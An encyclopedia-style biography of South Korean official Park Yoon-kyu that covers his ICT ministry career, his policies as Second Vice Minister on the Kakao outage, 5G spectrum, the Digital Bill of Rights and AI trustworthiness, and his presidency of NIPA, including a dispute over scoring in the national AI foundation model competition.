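# Park Yoon-kyu: career in South Korea's ICT ministries, as Second Vice Minister, and at NIPA

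## Education and civil service career up to 2022

Park Yoon-kyu (박윤규, born in Seoul in 1966) is a South Korean career official who has worked mostly in the bodies that run the country's telecommunications, broadcasting and digital policy. He ran the ICT (information and communications technology) Policy Office at the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which is in charge of AI policy, just before he became the ministry's Second Vice Minister, a post he held from June 2022 to February 2024. He now heads the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), the public body that carries out much of the government's support for AI companies. The press photograph *국정감사 업무보고하는 박윤규 정보통신산업진흥원장* (이, 2026) shows him reporting to a National Assembly committee in that role on 15 October 2026.

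Park Yoon-kyu went to Joongang High School and has a bachelor's degree in law from Korea University in Seoul and a master's in law from Georgetown University in the United States. He entered the civil service by passing the 37th Administrative Examination in 1993. These details come from Lim's *[Profile] Park Yoon-kyu, Director of Information and Communication Policy*, published in the Asia Business Daily when Park was promoted to vice minister. Lim gives no year for either degree, so Park may have gone to Georgetown before he joined the government or during a leave from it.

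### The examination and the career ladder

The Administrative Examination (행정고시) let graduates enter the Korean civil service at Grade 5, partway up a nine-grade scale on which Grade 9 is the lowest. It continues as the Grade 5 open competitive examination, which consists of written tests and interviews, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Recruitment in the Civil Service*. The ministry runs separate examinations for entry at Grade 7 and Grade 9.

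Ryu (2021), in *321 Final Successful Candidates for 5th Grade Civil Service Exam... 39.6% Women*, reported that 8,780 people sat the Grade 5 examination for administrative posts that year and 240 passed, or about one in 37. The average age of successful candidates, including those for technical posts, was 26.5. Park was close to that age in 1993, at 26 or 27, though the pass rate may have been different then.

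An official can rise from Grade 5 to Grade 4, the level of a director, who runs a division (과). Several divisions make up a bureau (국 or 관) under a director-general, and several bureaus make up an office (실) under an official who ranks as a deputy minister. Directors-general and deputy ministers have belonged to a Senior Civil Service since a 2005 reform. The reform abolished the rigid grades at the top and introduced regular reviews of whether senior officials are still qualified, as the Korea Institute of Public Administration explains in K-Developedia's *The Evolution of South Korea's Public Hiring System*. Ministries may open up to 20% of director, director-general and deputy minister posts to outside competition, and usually fill around 10% or more that way, according to *The civil service system of the Republic of Korea*, a government brochure. Most senior posts therefore still go to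 officials promoted from within.

English versions of Korean news stories tend to call the head of a division, a bureau or an office a "director", which obscures the differences in rank. Lim's headline calls Park a "director", although he was by then an office head, two ranks above a division director.

The president appoints the vice ministers, who rank above the office heads, but custom narrows the choice considerably. In the weeks before Park's promotion, Lim wrote in *ICT Management to be Handled by 2nd Vice Minister* that the Second Vice Minister had traditionally come from the office heads on the ministry's ICT side, and that no bureau chief had ever been promoted directly to the post. Officials also count seniority by examination year. When Song Sang-hoon, a bureau chief, was mentioned as a candidate early in the formation of the new government, critics objected that appointing him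 would break the order of seniority. Song had joined in 1997 through a special intake for people with doctorates, which put him level with the 40th or 41st examination cohort, while the First Vice Minister, Oh Tae-seok, came from the 35th. Song withdrew, and there was then talk of bringing in someone from the finance ministry. Park fit both customs more easily because he already headed an office and belonged to the 37th cohort, only two behind Oh's.

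### The ministries and Park's posts

The government reorganised its ICT ministries four times between 1993, when Park passed the examination, and 2017. In 1994 it created the Ministry of Information and Communication, which ran telecommunications policy and the large state programmes to build broadband networks. The new administration of Lee Myung-bak dissolved the ministry in February 2008. A new regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, took over telecommunications and merged with the old broadcasting regulator, while other ICT work went to other ministries, including the industry ministry.

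*From developmental to network state*, a study of these reorganisations, calls the old ministry the sector's "control tower" and describes the years after 2008 as an experiment with a more market-led approach, closer to that of the United States. The experiment was widely considered a failure. In 2013 President Park Geun-hye restored the central role and gave it to a very large Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, which MSIT replaced in July 2017.

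Below its minister, MSIT has two vice ministers and a separate headquarters for science, technology and innovation, which coordinates research policy across the government. The First Vice Minister oversees science and research, and the Second oversees ICT, which includes AI, telecommunications and cybersecurity. Nearly all of Park's known posts were in ICT or in the bodies that handled it before MSIT existed.

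| Body | Park's posts, in the order Lim lists them |
| --- | --- |
| Ministry of Information and Communication (1994–2008) | Head of the finance team |
| Korea Communications Commission (from 2008) | Director of the Channel Usage Broadcasting Division and of the Broadcasting Channel Policy Division |
| Korean embassy, probably in Washington | Counsellor |
| Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning (2013–2017) | Director of the ICT industry division, the informatization planning division, and the internet convergence and general policy division |
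| National Security Office, in the president's office | Senior administrator under the cybersecurity secretary |
| MSIT (from July 2017) | Head of the Radio Policy Bureau, then an ICT policy post, probably at bureau level |
| Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Head of the support group |
| MSIT | Head of the ICT Policy Office, until June 2022 |

Lim does not date these posts, so the best guide to when Park held them is when each ministry existed. He must have held the finance team post before the end of February 2008, possibly well over a decade after the examination. The list omits what he did in his first years as an official. He held the two broadcasting division posts in 2008 or later. "Channel usage" seems to be a literal translation of the Korean legal term for companies that supply programme channels to cable and satellite operators.

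Park's next listed post was probably counsellor at South Korea's embassy in Washington, where officials from the ministries in Seoul often serve for a few years. The English text gives the embassy as the "Embassy of the United States in Korea", which would put a Korean civil servant on the staff of a foreign government. This is probably a mistranslation of the Korean for "embassy in the United States".

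Park ran three divisions at the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning between 2013 and 2017. He then worked for the president's cybersecurity secretary, where he gained experience in security after working mostly on the industry and broadcasting sides of ICT.

Back at the ministry, by now MSIT, Park took over the Radio Policy Bureau, which manages the radio spectrum and decides which frequencies mobile operators can use. According to the World Bank's staff biography *Je Myung Ryu*, Ryu headed the bureau during the best-known decision of those years, the June 2018 auction of 5G frequencies, and oversaw the auction before moving to the bank that August. Park probably took the job after Ryu left, and Lim does not credit him with any particular decision there. Ryu has since become Second Vice Minister.

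Lim then lists Park as "Director of Information and Communication Policy Office" twice, once before and once after his time at the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an advisory body that President Moon Jae-in set up in 2017 to coordinate policy on AI, data and related technologies. These were probably posts of different rank. Korean has separate titles for the bureau-level official in charge of ICT policy (정보통신정책관) and the head of the whole ICT Policy Office (정보통신정책실장), but both can easily end up with the same English translation. Kang Do-hyun, who followed Park first as office head and then as vice minister, held both posts. His career list at the law firm Shin & Kim, 법무법인 세종's *강도현*, places him at bureau level between 2019 and 2022 and as office head from 2022 to 2024. If Park's path was the same, he led the ICT policy bureau, left to run the committee's support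 group, and returned one rank higher as head of the ICT Policy Office.

The OECD's speaker biography *Dohyun Kang* describes the head of the office Park returned to as a deputy minister responsible for AI, software and data, and for supporting newer industries such as blockchain, the metaverse and AI chips. Kang took over the office in August 2022, two months after Park left, so Park's duties there were probably much the same.

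Park's career was close to the standard path to Second Vice Minister. His predecessor, Cho Kyung-sik, passed the 34th examination in 1990 and then worked at the Ministry of Information and Communication, the Korea Communications Commission, the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning and MSIT, according to Joselgina, in *[Profile] Jo Kyung-sik, 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*. Cho had also worked on digital innovation in the president's office. Park's law degrees and cybersecurity work distinguished him slightly from Cho, who had studied business, public policy and finance.

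### The ICT regulatory sandbox

Lim singles out one achievement from these years, Park's work on the ICT regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a new product or service under a temporary exemption from rules that would otherwise block it. Lim writes that Park played "a significant role" in using the scheme to bring new services to market in mobility, the sharing economy, and services that replace face-to-face contact.

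Korea has several sandboxes under different ministries. The Office for Government Policy Coordination, which works for the prime minister, oversees the system, and MSIT is responsible for the ICT sandbox. Firms send their applications to NIPA, the agency Park now heads. According to the Korea Communications Agency (KCA), the procedure starts with a consultation, in which NIPA helps the firm define its business model, gives legal advice and helps with the paperwork. Some firms first ask for a quick check and learn within 30 days whether any regulation stands in their way. If none does, they can launch at once.

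If a rule does block the service, the next step depends mostly on how safe the service is. When the service is known to be safe and the rule is vague or unreasonable, the firm can get a temporary permit to sell the service while the government revises the law, followed by a regular permit. When safety is uncertain, the firm can apply for a pilot exemption, even if the law forbids the service outright. The exemption suspends some or all of the relevant rules for a limited trial. If the trial shows that the service is safe, the government amends the law and the firm gets a regular permit. If officials agree that the law should change but want more evidence on safety, the firm can formally request the revision, and its trial period is extended.

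Under both kinds of exemption, the authorities can limit how long a service runs, where it runs and how large it gets, as 법무법인 세종's *과학기술정보통신부, ICT 규제 샌드박스 신속 처리제 도입 및 적극행정 기반 조성* (2024) explains. The firm must also compensate users for any harm unless it can prove that it acted without intent or negligence, according to KCA. Under ordinary fault rules, the injured person would have to prove the firm's fault.

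The government's *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper* lists demand-responsive buses among the approved services. These buses go where passengers ask and have no fixed route or timetable, so they do not fit laws that license buses by route. An exemption lets them run while officials assess whether the service works and what licence would suit it. The list also includes shared kitchens, where several food businesses use the same premises, and driver's licences on mobile phones. These services fit the fields Lim mentions quite well, but the list covers all the Korean sandboxes, and Lim does not connect Park with any particular service.

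KCA counted 162 temporary permits and pilot exemptions granted under the ICT sandbox by the end of 2022. In the foreword to its March 2022 white paper, *신기술이 빛을 보게 하다*, the government credited all the sandboxes, not just the ICT one, with 4.8 trillion won of investment, 150 billion won of extra sales and about 6,000 new jobs over three years. The government was assessing its own programme, and some of that investment would presumably have come anyway.

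It is hard to tell how much of this was Park's doing. A review committee decides on the applications. It first met on 14 February 2019, so the work Lim praises falls between then and June 2022. Park held several posts in that period, and Lim does not say which of them involved the sandbox. The ICT policy posts are the most likely, since the scheme belongs to that side of the ministry. Lim wrote the article to mark a promotion and presents the praise as the view inside the ministry, without describing any rule that Park rewrote or dispute that he settled. The article is decent evidence that colleagues associated him with the scheme.

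The procedure he worked with was also slower than today's. The committee met 37 times between February 2019 and October 2024, or about once every two months, according to 법무법인 세종. In April 2025, the law began offering a shorter procedure to firms whose service is essentially the same as one the committee has already approved.

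## Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT, 2022 to 2024

Lim reported that President Yoon Suk-yeol appointed Park Second Vice Minister on 3 June 2022, less than a month after Yoon took office. Park replaced Cho Kyung-sik. On 23 February 2024, Yoon named Kang Do-hyun as the next Second Vice Minister, effective 26 February. Kang had earlier followed Park as head of the ICT Policy Office.

The presidential office said it expected Kang to respond quickly to changes in technology and make progress on AI, the telecommunications market and cybersecurity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Overhauls Ministry of Science and ICT*. The office's reported comments did not explain why Park was leaving. Yoon replaced the First Vice Minister and the head of the ministry's innovation headquarters on the same day, so he probably wanted new leadership across the ministry's top tier rather than to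 replace Park for anything he had done.

### The Kakao outage

On 15 October 2022 a fire broke out at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, run by the IT company SK C&C. It took down most of Kakao's services, including the messaging app KakaoTalk, and disrupted some services of its rival Naver. The outage affected much more than messaging because Koreans also used KakaoTalk to identify themselves in many business transactions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Korea's ICT ministry gives Kakao, SK and Naver one month*.

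The ministry set up a disaster response headquarters under its minister, Lee Jong-ho. Lee chaired the first recovery meeting on the morning of 16 October and Park chaired the second that evening, Oh reported in the Asia Business Daily. By the next day the ministry estimated the recovery at about 95%, but the last services took nearly a week to return.

Park then held two emergency meetings with industry. On 20 October he met data-centre operators, including KT Cloud, LG CNS and Samsung SDS, and promised standards for power supply and fire protection, with regular inspections, according to Oh, in *Ministry of Science and ICT to Establish IDC Power and Fire Protection*. The next day he met online service companies in Seoul, including Google, Netflix, Meta and Amazon Web Services.

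Experts and the press had been calling for more redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when something fails. Park told the companies that this could mean anything from a second server to a second data centre, and that it raised technical problems such as keeping the copies synchronised in real time. Oh's *Vice Minister Park Yoon-gyu* reported that he asked the foreign companies to share what they knew about preparing for failures, such as by shutting down parts of their infrastructure at random as a drill.

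Korean law already required network operators to prepare for disasters, and the ministry proposed extending this requirement to companies that offer services over those networks. Lawmakers had also introduced bills, and there were worries about overlapping rules. Jeong Chang-rim, the ministry's head of telecommunications policy, replied that the ministry was considering only companies above a certain size whose services mattered to daily life, according to Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT*. W.Media's *Korea ICT Ministry Addresses Data Centers Safety Measures* (2022) reports that the ministry also planned to exempt small and mid-sized data-centre companies.

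Minister Lee presented the results of the investigation on 6 December. By then, the government had received about 105,000 reports of damage from the Kakao outage, according to Cha's *Lee Jong-ho*. The ministry gave SK C&C, Kakao and Naver a month to come up with improvements.

### The 28 GHz decision

Park was also the public face of a much harsher decision that autumn. The three mobile operators, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, had received frequencies in the 28 GHz band in the government's 2018 allocation of 5G spectrum. The band can carry data very fast but only over short distances, so it needs many base stations. Each company had agreed to build 15,000 by the end of 2021. Together they built 5,059 of the required 45,000, about 11%, according to Oh in *KT·LGU+ Cannot Use 5G 28GHz Frequency Starting Today... Final Allocation Cancelled*.

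An evaluation committee scored the companies, giving 60% of the weight to measures such as past construction and 40% to their plans and explanations. A company needed 30 points to keep the band. Cha reported in *5G 28GHz Base Station Deployment Lagging* that SK Telecom scored 30.5, LG Uplus 28.9 and KT 27.3.

Park announced at a press briefing in Seoul on 18 November 2022 that the ministry intended to take the band away from KT and LG Uplus and cut six months from SK Telecom's five-year term. He said the government had encouraged and supported the operators and regretted the outcome. The government would look for a new operator and let only one of the existing three use the band.

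KT blamed the physical limits of 28 GHz signals, and LG Uplus warned that users of public Wi-Fi would lose service. But none of the three carriers objected to the sanctions at a hearing on 5 December, and the ministry made them final on 23 December. It let the companies keep using the band for Wi-Fi on certain subway lines until the end of November 2023.

Given a second chance, SK Telecom had to reach 15,000 base stations by the end of May 2023. It had installed only 1,650 when the ministry cancelled its licence too, according to RCR Wireless' *Korean government cancels SK Telecom's 28 GHz license*. A newcomer called Stage X won the band at a new auction in 2024, as CMS's *5G regulation and law in South Korea* notes, but the ministry disqualified it a few months later because it had not raised the promised capital. The policy therefore did not produce the new competitor Park had wanted.

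### The Digital Bill of Rights

At the data-centre meeting in October 2022, Park had said the government would use the Kakao accident to create "a new digital order". The phrase came from Yoon, who had called for such an order in a speech in New York the month before. The government's digital strategy listed tasks for creating this order, including writing a Digital Bill of Rights.

Park argued for it on 30 November 2022, at a meeting of officials and outside experts in Seoul. He said it was important to gather opinions widely and reach a social consensus, according to Lim's *Protecting Citizens' Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age*. Hong Seon-gi, a legal researcher, told the same meeting that the document would not be binding but could guide legislators.

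The government's starting point for drafting the charter was a study of long-term digital trends that the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research institute, and several academic societies had begun in 2021. The study described four possible futures, depending on whether a society puts innovation or stability first and whether many people or only a few share the benefits. The ministry's guide to the charter, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), reports that 62.3% of respondents to a public survey chose the "digital shared prosperity society", which combines innovation with shared benefits, and 27.4% chose a society that shares the benefits but puts safety first. The other two options were a "winner-takes-all" society and one that protects vested interests, which few people were likely to choose.

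In May 2023 the ministry set September as the deadline. Its list of problems included copyright in AI training data, students' use of AI in reports and exams, fake news made with deepfakes, and a possible tax on robots that replace workers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized*. KISDI and two other public institutes prepared the basic direction of the draft. A consultative body with members from groups for older people, disabled people and consumers discussed it in four meetings between March and September. The ministry held 14 consultation meetings in all, with participants from students and start-ups to university presidents, and opened an online forum.

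The body's third meeting, on 11 July 2023, reviewed the basic direction. Park called this "the first step toward incorporating diverse opinions", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting*. He promised that a full social discussion would follow. The government published the finished charter eleven weeks later, which left little time for that discussion.

The charter has a preamble and 28 articles in six chapters. In the preamble, the government declares a universal right to enjoy the benefits of digital technology.

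| Chapter | Articles | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Basic principles | 1–5 | One principle for each of the chapters below |
| 2. Freedom and rights | 6–11 | Access without discrimination, free expression, control over personal data, alternatives to digital services, rest from digital work |
| 3. Fair access and opportunity | 12–16 | Fair competition, digital assets, digital literacy, access to data, the social safety net |
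| 4. Safety and trust | 17–21 | Ethical development and use of technology, response to digital risks, privacy, a healthy digital environment, protection of children and adolescents |
| 5. Innovation | 22–25 | Freedom to innovate, regulatory reform, public support, settling conflicts over digital change |
| 6. Human welfare | 26–28 | Sustainability, the digital divide between countries, cooperation on international norms |

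The charter has no chapter devoted to AI. The most relevant articles are in the fourth chapter, which is based on the principle that technology must be trustworthy enough not to threaten the safety of individuals or society. The ministry considered the charter's broad scope an advantage over documents that deal only with AI, but because of that scope, the charter settled few specific questions about AI.

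The charter has no legal force and places no requirements or prohibitions on companies or individuals. The ministry reported it to the cabinet on 25 September 2023 without putting it through the National Assembly. The guide leaves specific legal changes to the ministries responsible for each subject.

Park presented the Digital Bill of Rights to the press in Seoul on the day of the cabinet meeting. He called it the first charter to cover the entire digital field, including AI, and said the government would work to make it a global standard. He said works created by AI were "a different issue from the Digital Bill of Rights" and that the culture ministry was looking into copyright. He also said there were "no concrete discussions yet" on whether one body should lead digital policy across the ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*.

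On 6 October 2023 he explained the charter to foreign correspondents at the Korea Press Center in Seoul. "Think of it as a constitution that lays the foundations," he said, according to The Washington Times (2023). He added that a society needs norms besides laws, such as ethics. Lee, in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*, also quotes him comparing it to the constitution, as a set of principles for lawmakers and companies to follow. The comparison is a bit generous, because nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the charter, whereas courts can strike down a law that violates the constitution.

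Park gave an example of the social problems behind it: self-service kiosks in shops, which the trend study had found to discriminate against disabled customers. He also said that automation was changing the nature of work, that national interests had divided the internet, and that people must always have a right to disconnect.

Several of the correspondents asked about research funding instead. The government was planning to cut the AI research budget of state-run institutes by about 28% in 2024, from 95.2 billion won to 68.4 billion won, and scientists were protesting against wider research cuts. Park answered that Korea's research spending had been inefficient, that funding for strategic sectors would continue, and that he was sure the budget would "rebound in 2025 and 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts*. He also rejected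 the suggestion that Korean companies had fallen too far behind. He said American firms would not be able to monopolise the market for very large AI models because Korean firms could compete in professional fields and in countries where English is not the native language.

When the correspondents brought up the electricity that AI and data centres use, Park pointed to the charter's article on reducing the environmental effects of digital technology. He said specific regulations on AI would follow.

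The charter had some effect inside the government. Officials from 24 ministries met on 30 October 2023 to discuss how to put it into practice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum*. In May 2024, after Park had left, the ministry published a follow-up plan with eight main tasks, including reforming copyright for AI-generated content by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end* (2024).

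### AI trustworthiness

The ministry had begun a separate, more practical programme on AI ethics and trustworthiness before Park became vice minister. The government's 2021 strategy, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*, lists safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness as the usual elements of trustworthiness. It gives the Korean chatbot Iruda as an example of the unexpected social problems AI was causing.

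On 8 June 2022, five days after his appointment, Park took part in the ministry's AI Ethics Policy Forum in Seoul, where the chatbot Iruda was again on the agenda. ScatterLab, the start-up behind Iruda, presented a draft ethics checklist it intended to follow voluntarily. According to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*, Park said that trust in AI was important if all citizens were to benefit equally from the industry, and he urged everyone involved in AI to contribute their views.

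ChatGPT came out that November, and in 2023 Park spent a good deal of time promoting voluntary measures to companies. On 11 May he held a meeting at Genesis Lab, a Seoul AI company, with representatives of Naver, LG and others. Officials and researchers presented a checklist that planners and operators could use to check their own compliance with the government's ethics standards. They also presented a development guide with technical requirements for developers, in versions for areas such as medicine and autonomous driving. Park said that ethics and reliability were "directly linked to the survival of companies", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*.

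He then began a tour of AI companies. On 15 June he visited Upstage, which ran a popular chatbot built on ChatGPT, and discussed its efforts to address hallucination, the tendency of AI models to state falsehoods confidently. He called ethics and reliability "a prerequisite for industrial development", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Yoon-gyu, 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT, Visits Upstage*. On 28 July he visited ESTsoft, a maker of AI-generated virtual presenters called "AI humans". He said these needed particular care because they talk directly to people and "can influence their words and actions", The Asia Business Daily's *Park Yoon-kyu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT* reported. ESTsoft's chief executive, Jung Sang-won, said the company told users they were dealing with an AI and was developing technology to detect AI-generated content, in response to concerns about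 deepfakes.

Park's quotes from these events read like prepared text from ministry announcements, and they are weaker evidence of his own views than his answers to the foreign press. Most are also very general. He described a specific way that AI could affect people only in his remark about AI humans, while companies and reporters supplied most of the detail on hallucination and deepfakes. He consistently presented trustworthiness as good for business, and his remedy was for companies to check themselves with the government's help.

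On 25 October 2023, Minister Lee, not Park, announced a ministry plan that went a little further, at a meeting with Naver, Kakao, LG and other companies. Private bodies would start to verify and certify AI systems on a voluntary basis in November, and some companies working on high-risk AI would join a pilot in December. The ministry would also publish a guidebook on high-risk AI in early 2024 and spend 22 billion won by 2027 on research into problems such as bias, opacity and malfunction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Introduce 'Watermark' on AI Creations*.

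The plan's most prominent measure was the watermark, a mark in AI-generated content that shows its origin. The ministry would recommend watermarks at first and consider making labels mandatory in phases after hearing from industry, according to *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023). The companies at the meeting agreed to introduce watermarks gradually, as the technology allowed. Park's side of the ministry handled AI policy, so he was presumably involved in the plan, but the press coverage does not mention him.

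In the commentary *South Korea: Digital Bill of Rights*, Kwang Bae Park, Chae and Mok, lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, saw a government preference for self-regulation in AI. That fits both the October plan and Park Yoon-kyu's company visits.

### The AI bill

The government also wanted a law. A bill for a basic act on AI had passed a subcommittee of the National Assembly in February 2023 but had yet to go through the full committee. Its central principle was "permit first, regulate later", under which the state should not restrict AI development unless it harms people's lives, safety or rights.

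Park made his clearest statement on the bill at the briefing for foreign correspondents on 6 October 2023. He said that a basic AI law would pass that year and might require digital watermarks on AI-generated content, according to The Washington Times. He accepted that the charter would guide this and later laws. So he favoured a general law with some specific duties, but he did not tell the correspondents what obligations developers of riskier systems should have.

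His forecast was wrong. In February 2024, the month he left, the bill had been stuck for nearly a year, mainly because civic groups opposed the "permit first" principle, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Watermarking AI-Generated Content Mandatory in US and EU... What About Korea?*. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security who had attended Park's November 2022 meeting on the Digital Bill of Rights, argued that the Assembly should make watermarks mandatory by amending existing laws, since a basic act needed more public discussion. In April 2024, the ministry, under Kang, was still urging the Assembly to pass the whole bill, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*.

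The bill lapsed, and members of the next Assembly had introduced ten new ones by October 2024, according to Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스*. The Assembly merged the proposals into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* records. Park had left the ministry ten months earlier. The act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

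The act keeps much of the voluntary approach of Park's time. It provides for ethics principles, private ethics committees and government support for certification, but it also imposes transparency duties (text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI). The government issued new national AI ethics principles in August 2026. Experts criticised them as a broad declaration of values without enforceable rules, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). The government replied that it would add guidance based on real cases and self-checklists for each sector, much like those Park had promoted to companies three years earlier.

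## President of NIPA

NIPA carries out MSIT's industrial policies. The ministry sets each programme's aims, and NIPA typically helps choose the companies and supplies them with money or computing power. Its plans for 2026 covered 92 support projects worth 3 trillion won, according to Digital Today (2026). These ranged from AI models for particular industries to two regional projects, in North Jeolla and South Gyeongsang, that will each get 1 trillion won by 2030 for factories built around AI-controlled machines.

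The science minister also appoints NIPA's president, for a three-year term, after a committee screens the candidates, according to Cha in *'Kyeongpyeong D Grade' Korea Information and Communication Industry Promotion Agency*. Park's predecessor, Heo Seong-wook, came straight from running MSIT's network policy office and took over in February 2022, according to Cha in *Ministry of Science and ICT Appoints Heo Seong-wook*. Heo's term would have ended in February 2025, but handovers at NIPA are not always on time. The term of the president before Heo had been due to end in October 2021.

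Park was in office by 9 September 2025, when he attended the launch of the government's main AI project. Press coverage does not give his start date, the length of his term, or what he did after leaving the ministry in February 2024. If he took over when Heo's full term ended and was appointed for the usual three years, his term will end in 2028.

### The independent AI foundation model project

In the project launched that day, teams compete to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt for their own products. The target is at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five National AI Teams Awarded 'K-AI' Emblem*. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at the launch that without such models, Koreans would build services on other countries' technology.

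LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage led the five original teams. The government provides GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models) and helps pay for top researchers from overseas. After each round, it drops the weakest teams.

The plan was to eliminate one team in the first round, but two went out, Naver Cloud and NC AI, leaving three. NIPA then held an extra call in January 2026 for a fourth team, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. On 18 August the ministry and NIPA announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had reached the third and final round and that Motif had been eliminated, according to 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*. The ministry valued the GPUs for the next stage at about 40 billion won per team, based on six months' rent, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부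 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

The second round combined benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, with the judgement of experts and users. The ministry published the top score for each item two days after the result, and 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the details:

| Item | Maximum | Average of four teams | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
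| Benchmark of the National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Upstage advanced without getting the top score on any item. Safety and reliability were two of the seven areas in the National Information Society Agency's benchmark, and together they were worth about four points out of 100 if all seven had equal weight.

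### The dispute over the second round

The Artificial Analysis index combines the results of several tests into one score. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif at first accepted its elimination from the project, then changed its mind nine days later, but said it would not join the third round, according to 유 (2026) in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*.

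Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores and criteria and to reconsider the decision. It questioned how the ministry had converted index scores into points and whether the expert and user evaluations were fair, according to 서울신문's *모티프 “성능 지표 1등인데 독파모 탈락”… 평가기준 공개 요청·이의 신청* (2026). The ministry defended its weighting and promised a final decision within 15 days. On the evening of 27 August, it published the total scores: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif. 이, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, discussed the scores in a ZDNet Korea column the next day.

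The choice of how to convert index scores into points was enough to change who went through. The ministry seems to have divided each score by four, which turns Motif's exact score of 47.4 into the published 11.9 points. Motif's score was about 50% higher than LG's, but that earned it only about four extra points. If the ministry had instead given the best model the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished slightly ahead of LG. Both methods are reasonable for a score out of 100.

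Critics also objected that the user testers knew which company had made each model, which could favour well-known firms. The ministry had shown company and model names since the first round, after consulting the teams, because it thought testers could identify a model from its answers anyway. This argument is more convincing for testers who headed AI start-ups than for members of the public, who were probably less familiar with the models and less likely to try to identify them.

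SK Telecom ranked first among the start-up heads and LG among the public. Both are household names in Korea, so the results fit the criticism, but the two companies may simply have had more usable models. The best and worst user scores were five points apart, while Motif finished 3.2 points behind third place. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the public's scores had not affected who advanced and that no single item had been decisive, though he said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability.

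Motif also drew complaints. AfterQuery, an American data company that helps developers improve their benchmark results, said it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, 서 reported. People in the industry suspected Motif of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to particular tests. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that the company had bought the data to make the model better at agent tasks in general, in which an AI carries out a series of steps for its user, and that the higher scores were a result of this.

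Before the result, the ministry had asked Artificial Analysis to look into benchmaxing. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so the ministry did not penalise anyone for it. ZDNet Korea reported that rival teams still complained that Motif was attacking the evaluation without answering questions about its own model.

Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the national AI strategy committee, took the criticism of the format seriously. He argued that Korea must be able to build competitive models itself in case it loses access to the strongest foreign ones. But 안 and a colleague reported on 31 August that he also wanted to reconsider whether the competition was still the right method. A week later, he said that both rounds had shortcomings and that the committee would work with the ministry on better criteria (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*).

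Park replied to the criticism at a press conference in Seoul on 26 November. He said NIPA was trying to create criteria that every company could agree to and was seriously discussing how to fix the problems people had raised. He added that perfect criteria were hard to achieve in the first evaluation of this kind, and that he would prefer companies not to attack the parts they disliked once the evaluation was over (이, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*).

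NIPA stressed that the teams had agreed to the earlier criteria too. Their agreement is a fair answer to a team that complains only after losing, but it does not show that the criteria measured the right things.

The third round will keep the same broad structure, but the expert evaluation will be more thorough and the user evaluation fairer. Moon Jang-won, who heads NIPA's AI utilisation division, said the agency was working on a way for users to judge the models neutrally. NIPA would not say whether it would hide the company names.

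Park was positive about the project as a whole. He acknowledged that people might question the value of a benchmark organisation's recognition, but said outsiders now ranked Korea among the world's top three countries for AI models. NIPA is preparing a follow-up project to develop frontier AI, which the government plans to finance through investments from a public fund.

### The GPU plan for 2027

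NIPA also controls much of the computing power that Korean AI developers get from the state. The government pays cloud companies to buy and install GPUs and lets them keep some for their own business to help cover their costs. NIPA holds the right to use the rest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*.

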